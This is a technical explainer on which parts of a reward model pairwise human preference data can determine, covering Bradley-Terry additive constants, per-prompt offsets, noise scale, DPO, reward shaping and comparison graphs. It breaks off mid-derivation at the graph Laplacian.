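# Identifiability of reward models up to an additive constant

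## What comparisons tell a reward model, and what "identifiable" means

A reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that gives a numerical score to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of language models usually fit this function to human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", then tune the language model towards responses with high scores. These judgements carry information about the differences between scores but not about their overall level. If one reward model gives three responses the scores 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 7, 6 and 5, comparisons among the three responses can't distinguish the two models, however many are collected. Statisticians say that comparisons identify the reward at best up to an additive constant.

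### From ranked responses to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, is an example of the whole procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written. For a second dataset, of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

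To build the reward model, the team removed the fine-tuned model's final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number. In the last stage, the language model generated responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Contractors also rated responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality when the team evaluated its finished models, but those ratings are not used in the reward model's training loss.

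Any two contractors picked the same response only 72.6% of the time. This disagreement is useful. If every labeller always picked the better response, comparisons would show which response was better but not by how much. When labels are noisy, how often labellers pick the worse response measures the gap between the two. Converting that frequency into a gap requires an assumption about the noise, and most reward models make the same one.

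### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero, so when two rewards are equal, either option is equally likely to be preferred. The model dates from 1952, and in its original form each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $w_i$ and beats $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$. This form already has a free constant because, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains, multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Requiring the strengths to sum to 1 fixes the constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score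 $r$ can take any real value. Multiplying every strength by the same number then adds the same constant to every score.

Why this curve and not another? One answer starts from a hidden utility. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the utility of a response as $U(x,y) = r(x,y) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fresh random draw for each response, and assume that the response with the higher utility wins. The noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which $P(\epsilon < t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Now let $m = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. The first response wins when the second response's noise is smaller than $\epsilon + m$. If $\epsilon$ equals $t$, that happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+m)})$. Averaging over $t$ with the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $u = e^{-t}$, gives

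$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-m})\big)\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-m})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \sigma(m).$$

Economists also know this fact from models of consumer choice. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) lists it among the useful features of this distribution, which it calls Extreme Value Type I.

The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat it as the bias of a randomly chosen annotator. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the task. They add that the same formula results if the scores are fixed and the randomness is in the act of judging. Replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise gives the older Thurstone model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution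 function instead of the sigmoid. In all these versions, the preference probability depends on the reward only through the difference $m$.

Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the labels actually collected, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a yes-or-no classifier whose input is the difference between two scores.

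### Three responses, two rewards

Take one prompt and three responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A second candidate reward gives them 7, 6 and 5.

| Comparison | Difference under 2, 1, 0 | Difference under 7, 6, 5 | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 0.881 |

The noise in this example is roughly realistic. Two independent labellers would agree on which of A and B is better 61% of the time ($0.731^2 + 0.269^2$), and on which of A and C is better 79% of the time. The agreement rate between InstructGPT's labellers, 72.6%, falls between these.

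The last column is the same for both rewards because of a one-line cancellation. For any constant $c$,

$$\big(r(x,y) + c\big) - \big(r(x,y') + c\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

Zhao gives this proof in a slightly stronger form, in which the constant may differ from prompt to prompt.

A constant added to every score also cancels in the loss, which depends only on score differences. Suppose that A wins 73.1% of its comparisons with B. A model that scores A one point above B has an average loss of 0.582 on this pair. The loss rises to 0.693 if the scores are equal and to 0.665 if A is two points ahead, so training pushes the difference towards 1 from either side. Adding five to both scores doesn't change the loss. If the network's last step adds the same bias to every score, the gradient of the loss with respect to that bias is zero, so the bias keeps its initial value unless weight decay changes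 it.

Practitioners therefore choose the reward's level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the bias so that the contractors' demonstrations had a mean score of 0, explaining that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) instead requires the scores to sum to zero, which would turn both of the candidate rewards above into 1, 0 and −1. Such a convention, called a normalisation, selects one reward from a set of equivalent ones without adding information about which is true.

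### Identifiable, as opposed to well estimated

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observable data. Bradley-Terry rewards are not identifiable in this sense, because the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same preference probabilities.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply the weaker notion that fits. Let $f(r)$ be what an unlimited supply of data would reveal if $r$ were the true reward. Here that is the full list of preference probabilities. Let $T$ be a set of transformations of rewards, such as "add a constant". Then the data determine the reward up to $T$ when

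$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad r_2 = t(r_1) \text{ for some } t \in T.$$

The "if and only if" has two parts. The cancellation has already proved the first, that adding a constant to every reward changes no probability. The second, that rewards giving the same probabilities can differ only by a constant, needs a separate argument. For A, B and C, we can use the fact that the sigmoid is strictly increasing and so has an inverse. Applying the inverse to the probability 0.731 gives $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$, so A must lie one point above B, and B one point above C by the same calculation. Every reward that fits therefore has the form $(c+2,\ c+1,\ c)$. This calculation requires knowing the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. Fang and colleagues similarly attribute identifiability up to an additive constant to the fixed noise distribution in the Bradley-Terry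 model.

Non-identifiability does not depend on sample size, but it is easy to confuse with the uncertainty that comes from having finite data. Suppose labellers compare A with B 100 times and A wins 73. The estimated difference in their scores is $\log(73/27) = 0.99$, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.04 either side of the estimate, but the comparisons still provide no information about the common level of the scores.

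Ouyang and colleagues ran into both an estimation problem and an identification problem. When they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. They fixed this estimation problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which gave much better validation accuracy. They had to choose the additive constant themselves, because no training procedure could have recovered it from their comparisons.

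Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) link the loss to the infinite-data definition in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss matches the true preference probabilities as closely as the model allows. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. If some reward the model can represent generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption that real labels may violate, the best fit reproduces the true probability for essentially every pair in the data. The theorem gives no guarantee for pairs that never occur. Pukdee and colleagues treat the error from finite samples separately, and find that it depends on the sizes of the reward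 differences and on how strongly the comparisons connect the responses.

That finite-sample error matters because preference data for language models are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare whole models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ labels. Reward models compensate by computing scores from features of the text, so a label on one response also shifts the scores of similar responses. Some of what a model appears to have learned about the reward therefore depends on how the network generalises and is not supported by the labels alone.

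### The margin

The margin is the difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The true margin uses the reward that generated the labels, and the learned margin uses the fitted model's reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. A margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a margin of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Margins add along a chain of responses, so the odds multiply, which is why probabilities of 0.731 for A over B and for B over C give 0.881 for A over C.

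Developers should inspect a reward model's margins rather than its raw scores, because a shift changes the scores but not the margins. The mean score of A, B and C is 1 under one reward and 6 under the other, so a rule such as "accept anything above 4" rejects all three responses in the first case and accepts all three in the second. A histogram of raw scores over many prompts is even less reliable. The offset can differ for every prompt, so even the histogram's width may reflect only those offsets. A histogram of within-prompt margins is unaffected by them. Zhao concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the downstream behaviour it leads to, and should not read a raw score as an absolute utility.

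A learned margin can still be wrong. A model that has memorised a few labels that happened to favour A might score A five points above B, which predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time when the true rate is 73.1%. More labels on the pair would reveal this error.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same constant drops out of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual tuning objective: find the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, meaning the language model viewed as a distribution over responses, that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

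$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the bracket is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities and $Z(x)$ is the factor that makes the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from every comparison, and DPO puts the log-probability ratio straight into the Bradley-Terry loss in the place of the reward. Take $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives A, B and C a third each. Rewards 2, 1 and 0 then lead to a policy with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whose log ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Rewards 7, 6 and 5 lead to the same policy and the same log ratios. The margins are still 1, 1 and 2, so a DPO-trained model is open to the same inspection as an explicit reward model.

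### The order of the checks

To find out what a dataset determines about the reward, one can first work out which rewards give the same preference probabilities, which requires no labels. The pattern of comparisons then shows whether the data can narrow the reward down to that set. If no comparison links a response to the others, its reward relative to theirs is undetermined. The learned margins are worth reading only after these two steps, and margins that stay near zero or grow without bound point to a degenerate reward. Repeated labels on the same pairs give an estimate of the true margins that doesn't depend on the reward model. They also allow a test of whether any single reward per response could have produced the labels. Fitting the model several times and comparing the results then tests recovery directly. The additive constant can be left until last, because whether it is needed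 depends on what the reward is for, and finding it requires data about single responses.

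## Working out which rewards the data cannot tell apart

The first check is to write down the probability of each possible label as a function of the reward, then find every change to the reward that leaves all of these probabilities the same. The data determine exactly the quantities that keep their value under all of those changes.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. With $f(r)$ again standing for the full list of label probabilities, let $r'$ be any other reward and $g(r)$ something one wants to know, such as the margin of A over B, or the score of A. The data settle $g$ when

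$$f(r') = f(r) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r') = g(r).$$

The data determine the margin of A over B, but not the score of A itself. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from $f(r)$ has all the ambiguities of $f(r)$, so a better algorithm can't recover the score.

A list of harmless changes may be too short unless a separate argument, usually running the formula backwards, rules out all others.

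### A separate constant for every prompt

In most preference data, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that two rewards $r$ and $r'$ give the same probability for every such pair. Inverting the sigmoid shows that they have the same margins, and rearranging the equation between margins gives

$$r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2).$$

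The difference between the two rewards is therefore the same for every response to prompt $x$. We call this difference the prompt offset, $c(x)$. The argument does not constrain how the offsets of different prompts are related.

To see what this leaves open, give the prompt behind A, B and C a companion prompt with two responses, D and E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
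| Second reward | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −2 |

The second reward adds 5 to the first reward's scores on the first prompt and subtracts 2 on the second. The score differences within each prompt stay the same, so within-prompt comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards. Yet D has the highest score of all five responses under the first reward, and A has the highest under the second. The data therefore can't determine whether D is a better answer to its prompt than A is to its own.

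The data leave one free constant per prompt, so the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model leave 33,000 free constants. The team chose one of them when it shifted the model's bias, and the way the network generalises across prompts set the rest. Some accounts, such as that of Fang and colleagues, state the invariance with a single number $b$ for the whole reward function. Adding the same number to every reward does not affect the fit to the data, but it is a special case of adding a separate offset for each prompt.

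Comparing answers across prompts would remove some of this freedom. If labellers also compared how well A answers its prompt with how well D answers its own, and the same formula described their choices, the two offsets would have to be equal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that Bradley-Terry and DPO identify reward differences only on the pairs that the comparisons cover, so missing comparisons within a prompt can create further free constants.

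### Noise of unknown size

The standard formula also fixes the amount of noise. To see the effect of that choice, put a noise scale $s > 0$ into the model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{s}\right).$$

Multiplying $r$ and $s$ by the same positive number changes nothing. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with noise of scale 1 give the same labels as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with noise of scale 10. Large differences judged carelessly look like small differences judged with care. Bradley-Terry reward models set $s = 1$, so a learned margin of 1 means "one unit of labelling noise". If $s$ is unknown but common to all prompts, the harmless changes are

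$$r(x,y) \;\to\; k\,r(x,y) + c(x), \qquad k > 0,$$

and the ratio of any two margins is still determined, including margins from different prompts.

That last property fails if some prompts produce noisier judgements than others, as we would expect when some requests are vague. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) replaces $s$ with a prompt-dependent scale $q(x)$. The labels then determine only the margin divided by $q(x)$, and the factor $k$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the noise has scale 1 on the first prompt above and scale 3 on the second. D's margin over E is 3 and A's margin over B is 1, but both win 73.1% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit assigns each pair a margin of 1. Comparing learned margins across prompts therefore assumes equal noise, which the preference labels can't confirm.

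Could labels of preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better", supply the missing unit? Khorasani and colleagues prove a result for an idealised version of this question. Let each comparison $e$ have a known threshold $m_e$ in reward units, and suppose that one could observe the score

$$\Gamma_e = \frac{\text{margin}_e - m_e}{q}.$$

These scores determine $q$ and all the compared margins unless the thresholds can be written as differences between numbers assigned to the responses. Suppose the margins for A–B, B–C and A–C are 1, 1 and 2, every threshold is 1, and $q = 2$. The scores are then 0, 0 and 0.5. Adding the first two and subtracting the third eliminates the unknown rewards and leaves $-0.5 = -1/q$, so $q = 2$. With thresholds of 1, 1 and 2, the same calculation gives $0 = 0$, which does not determine the scale.

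The result doesn't carry over directly to real data. Khorasani and colleagues point out that observed strength labels don't supply these scores, and that most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, too few to identify the scale. Their method instead fits one scale function across all prompts, and they don't claim that it recovers the true noise.

Fang and colleagues let the noise vary even between responses to the same prompt. In their Gaussian reward model, the utility of a response follows a normal distribution with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$, so that

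$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\sqrt{s(x,y)^2 + s(x,y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Their Proposition 1 gives two harmless changes. Adding a constant $b$ to $r$ leaves the numerator alone. Multiplying both $r$ and $s$ by a positive constant $c$ multiplies numerator and denominator equally. With comparisons only within prompts, and no restriction on the two functions, both constants can again differ by prompt.

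For small sets of responses, other changes are also harmless, which the proposition doesn't rule out. Two settings of the model for A, B and C give an example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setting: reward (variance) | 2 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
| Second setting: reward (variance) | 2.4 (0.24) | 1.4 (0.76) | 0 (1.20) |

Under both sets of rewards, A beats B 84.1% of the time, B beats C 84.1% of the time and A beats C 97.7% of the time. No shift and rescaling turns one set into the other, because the first has equal steps and the second has steps of 1 and 1.4. The data can't tell them apart because there are fewer equations than unknowns. Comparing $K$ responses in every pair gives $K(K-1)/2$ probabilities, while $2K - 2$ unknowns remain after one fixes the level and the scale. Three responses give 3 equations for 4 unknowns, and it takes four responses to have as many equations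 as unknowns. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so their labels alone determine little more than which response has the higher mean. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding labels on single responses, which is another use of anchors.

### A link function nobody knows

The sigmoid and the normal curve are both assumptions about labellers. Suppose we know only that the link function $F$ is strictly increasing and treats the two responses symmetrically, so that $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$. Both the link and the reward are then unknown. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, call two link-reward pairs observationally equivalent when they generate the same distribution of comparisons. They describe translation as the only invariance in ordinary preference learning with a single objective.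 This holds only if the link and its scale are known.

When $F$ is free, a preference probability shows only how a margin ranks against other margins. If C's reward is raised to 0.5, the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.5. Under the sigmoid, A then beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.622 and A beats C with probability 0.818. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0.9 give the same three probabilities under a link that rises steeply near zero and satisfies $F(0.1) = 0.622$, $F(1) = 0.731$ and $F(1.1) = 0.818$. The margin of A over B is twice the margin of B over C in the first set of rewards and ten times it in the second.

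With the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B as often as B beats C. Under any strictly increasing link function, equal probabilities imply equal differences in reward, so B's reward must be halfway between A's and C's.

In 1958, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that choice probabilities can determine a utility up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. The theorem requires that $P(a,b) \geq P(c,d)$ exactly when $P(a,c) \geq P(b,d)$. It also requires a rich enough set of options that if one option beats $a$ less often than some rate $q$ and another beats it more often, a third beats it at exactly the rate $q$. Under these conditions, there is a utility $u$ such that $P(a,b) \geq P(c,d)$ exactly when $u(a) - u(b) \geq u(c) - u(d)$, and any other utility with this property is a positive multiple of $u$ plus a constant.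 The richness condition makes it possible to find an option halfway in utility between two others, and repeating this builds a scale. After setting two points on the scale to 0 and 1, one can read the link between utility differences and choice probabilities off the observed probabilities.

In principle, then, not knowing the link leaves no more undetermined than not knowing a common noise scale, but in practice it leaves more, because a prompt has a limited set of sampled responses and checking that two probabilities are equal requires many labels on both pairs. Without those labels, the estimated ratio between margins depends partly on the assumed curve. If labels really come from normal noise, and A beats B 84.1% of the time and C 97.7% of the time, then A's true margin over C is twice its margin over B. Converting the same percentages with the sigmoid gives margins of 3.76 over C and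 1.67 over B, a ratio of about 2.25.

### Labels without noise

Now suppose that labellers never make mistakes. A wins every comparison with B and C, and B wins every comparison with C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these labels, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards preserves the labels, and the function can differ by prompt. Perfect labels on single responses therefore give only what economists call ordinal information, which covers the order of the rewards, and not cardinal information, which also covers the relative sizes of the differences between them.

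Noisy labels show how far apart two rewards are as well as which is higher, because a known link function converts error rates into reward differences. Skalse and colleagues prove that in multi-step tasks, too, noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless comparisons of the same behaviour.

Whether noisy labels help identify the sizes of reward gaps depends on the exact form of the noise. They help only when labellers make more errors on small gaps than on large ones. If labellers pick the worse response 10% of the time regardless of the gap, every comparison splits 90% to 10%, and the sizes can't be inferred from the noise.

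The errors must also be frequent enough to count. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, the expected value is −0.5 and the safe action is better. Noiseless labels on the outcomes are the same in both cases, because they rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss.

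Bradley-Terry noise separates the two cases in theory, but with these numbers a labeller prefers safety to a win only about once in 60,000 judgements in the first case and once in 8,000 in the second. A team with a thousand labels would probably see no such judgements in either case. A dataset of easy comparisons can therefore behave like noiseless data even though the model assumes noise. If all the rewards were divided by ten, the labeller would prefer the win 75.0% of the time in the first case and 71.1% in the second, and a thousand labels would usually be enough to distinguish them.

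Choices between gambles provide cardinal information even when the chooser makes no errors. Someone who prefers an even chance of A or C to a certain B shows that A's advantage over B exceeds B's advantage over C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of utility on such preferences, which determine utility up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.

### Behaviour over several steps

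Reward learning began with tasks such as robot control, in which an agent takes many actions and labellers compare stretches of its behaviour. Here the reward $R(s,a,s')$ is for a single step, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$. The return $G$ of a stretch is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because labellers compare returns, identifiability depends on how far returns determine the rewards of individual steps.

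One way to change the rewards without changing the comparisons is potential shaping. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After $n$ steps the return has changed by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, and over a complete trajectory the change is $-\Phi(s_0)$.

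Suppose response A now takes two steps, through a middle state $m$, with rewards 1 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.5$. Its return is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Setting $\Phi(m) = 4$ and all other potentials to zero changes the step rewards to 3 and −2. The return is still $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, so someone who judges only complete behaviour can't tell which step earned the reward.

The prompt offset is the one-step case of potential-based shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the response ends the task, shaping changes $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y) - \Phi(x)$.

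How much of this freedom remains depends on what labellers see. Skalse and colleagues analyse the main possibilities, assuming unlimited data. For noisy labels, they also assume a Bradley-Terry formula in which a known noise parameter $\beta$ multiplies the returns. In every case, the comparisons don't constrain the rewards of steps that never appear in them, so the results below cover only the steps that do appear.

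If labellers make noisy comparisons between complete trajectories, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping in which the potential has the same value $k$ at every starting state (Theorem 3.9). Comparing each trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory gives every return up to a constant. All trajectories share this constant because, in the theorem, labellers can compare trajectories with different starting states. If they compare only trajectories with the same starting state, as in language-model data, each starting state gets its own constant.

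Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length leave nothing free, not even a constant (Theorem 3.8). The proof uses an empty fragment, in which the agent has done nothing yet. Its return is 0 by definition, whatever the reward function. If labellers prefer a single step to the empty fragment with probability $p$, the reward of the step is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding a constant to every step's reward would raise a single step's return but leave the empty fragment's return at 0, so we could detect the constant from labels that compare the two. Comparing a one-step fragment with its two-step extension has a similar effect, because the first step cancels and the discounted reward of the second remains. In practice, people may find it hard to compare a step with nothing. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the theorem to the very flexible comparisons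 it allows.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes noiseless comparisons between fragments, but reordering the rewards of single steps or moving a reward across zero always does, again because of the empty fragment (Theorem 3.10). Whether other changes to the rewards affect the comparisons depends on the task. In a task with one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and $1+\gamma$, taking the better action once has the same return as taking the worse one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. (The printed proof swaps the two actions in its final equation.) In another task, where the first step has a positive reward and every later step has zero reward, changing the first reward to any other positive number leaves the comparisons the same. Comparing sums of rewards can therefore give cardinal information without any noise, provided that the task contains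 suitable combinations.

Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping with a common starting value and positive rescaling both leave noiseless comparisons between complete trajectories unchanged (Theorem 3.11). They add that other changes to the reward also preserve these comparisons in at least some tasks, and they leave the full list as an open problem. When the data are preferences between gambles over complete trajectories, shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that preserve them (Theorem 3.12).

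### When segments have equal length

Datasets for multi-step tasks usually contain neither empty fragments nor pairs of different lengths. Knox and colleagues study pairs of segments with the same number of steps, and their test is weaker than recovery of the reward. They assume an infinite dataset that contains every pair of segments of the chosen length, labelled according to some preference model. The model is identifiable if every reward function and discount rate that fits the data perfectly leads to the same optimal policies as the true ones. Most earlier work assumes that labellers compare the sum of rewards along each segment, and Knox and colleagues show three ways in which this model fails the test.

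Noiseless labels cause one failure of identifiability, as in the gamble above. Knox and colleagues also give an example without chance. For instance, an agent might either stop at once for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour to the finish. If each detour step has a reward of −1, the detour is better, with a total of −2. If each step has a reward of −6, the detour totals −12 and stopping is better. Labellers who see one step at a time prefer a detour step to stopping in both cases.

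Even with noise, comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Adding $c$ to each step adds $c$ times the length to the undiscounted return of both segments, so it cancels. The constant can still change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, which it can do in two steps or in five. The returns are −2 and −5, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to every step changes the returns to 2 and 5, and an agent that never reaches the goal does better still. In experiments on grid worlds that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically without a workaround for this problem. The constant is harmless if every trajectory from a given state has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length of tasks.

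Finally, labels on one-step segments cannot identify the discount rate $\gamma$, because these segments have no later rewards to discount. But the choice of $\gamma$ can change which behavior is best. A reward of 1 now is better than a reward of 1.5 on the next step at $\gamma = 0.5$, but worse at $\gamma = 0.9$. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use segments of length one. The missing discount rate has no consequences if each episode ends after one response, but it would matter if someone reused the reward to plan a long conversation.

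An alternative is to assume that labellers compare regret, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so a dataset of every possible pair ranks the optimal segments at the top, which identifies the optimal policies. The argument holds for any link function that favours the segment with lower regret, with or without noise.

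This result is stronger for choosing a policy than for measuring a reward, because knowing which option ranks highest doesn't necessarily determine the sizes of the gaps below it. It also assumes that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour. For two complete responses to one prompt, the regret model and the summed-reward model coincide, because a response's regret is the best available reward for that prompt minus the response's reward, and the best available reward cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. Switching to regret therefore doesn't remove the prompt offset from ordinary language-model data.

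### The cases side by side

The table assumes unlimited labels on every pair of the stated kind. Both $k$ and $k(x)$ are positive, and the last six rows omit the rewards of steps that never occur in the comparisons.

| How the labels arise | Harmless changes to the reward | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Within prompts, known link and noise scale | Add $c(x)$ | Every margin within a prompt |
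| Within and across prompts, known link and noise scale | Add one constant | Every difference between scores |
| Within prompts, one unknown noise scale | $k\,r + c(x)$ | Ratios of margins, also between prompts |
| Within prompts, noise scale differs by prompt | $k(x)\,r + c(x)$ | Ratios of margins within a prompt |
| Within prompts, Gaussian noise that differs by response | At least a shift, and a rescaling of reward and noise together; more if there are few responses | Order within a prompt, and margins divided by their noise |
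| Within prompts, one unknown link, rich set of responses | $k\,r + c(x)$ | Ratios of margins, and the link up to its unit |
| Within prompts, one unknown link, few responses | Any change that preserves the ranking of the margins | Order within a prompt, and the ranking of the margins |
| Within prompts, no noise | Any increasing function, chosen separately for each prompt | Order within a prompt |
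| Fragments of all lengths, known noise | None | The reward of every step |
| Complete trajectories, known noise | Shaping with one value at all starting states | Differences between returns |
| Segments of equal length, known noise | At least a constant per step, if every step earns reward | Differences between the segments' returns |
| Fragments of all lengths, no noise | At least rescaling; at most changes that preserve order and zero | Order and sign of step rewards, and sometimes their ratios |
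| Complete trajectories, no noise | At least rescaling, and shaping with one starting value | Order of returns |
| Gambles over complete trajectories, no noise | Rescaling, and shaping with one starting value | Ratios of differences between returns |

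## Checking that the comparisons tie the responses together

The results so far assume labels on every pair of the stated kind. Real datasets contain only a fraction of the possible pairs, and the missing ones can leave more than the usual additive constant undetermined. Checking for this requires only a list of which pairs of responses labellers compared, not the labels themselves. The list defines a comparison graph, in which each response is a point and an edge joins each pair on the list.

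### One constant for each separate part

Suppose the prompt behind A, B and C has a fourth response, F, with a reward of −1, and labellers compare only A with B and C with F. The first response in each pair wins 73.1% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, C and F fit these labels, but so do rewards of 2, 1, 10 and 9. The best response is A under the first set of rewards and C under the second.

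Let $h$ be the difference between two rewards that fit the same labels. Then $h$ has the same value at both ends of every edge, so it is constant on each connected part of the graph, but its values on different parts can differ. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant only within a connected part. A prompt whose graph has $k$ parts has $k$ free constants. One is the ordinary prompt offset, and the other $k-1$ are reward differences between responses to the same prompt, which a reward model is supposed to supply.

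More labels on A–B and C–F would never close this gap. Labels on any pair that crosses it, such as B and C, would.

### The graph Laplacian

A graph can also be connected but only weakly. To measure this, take any change $h$ to the scores and add up the squared changes it makes to the compared margins:

$$S(h) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (h_i - h_j)^2.$$

If $S(h)$ is small, the labels will barely register the change. Expanding each square gives $h_i^2 + h_j^2 - 2h_ih_j$, so $h_i^2$ appears once for every edge that response $i$ has. The graph Laplacian $L$ stores these coefficients in a matrix. Its diagonal holds the number of edges at each response, and it has −1 wherever two responses share an edge and 0 elsewhere. For the chain A–B, B–C, C–F it is

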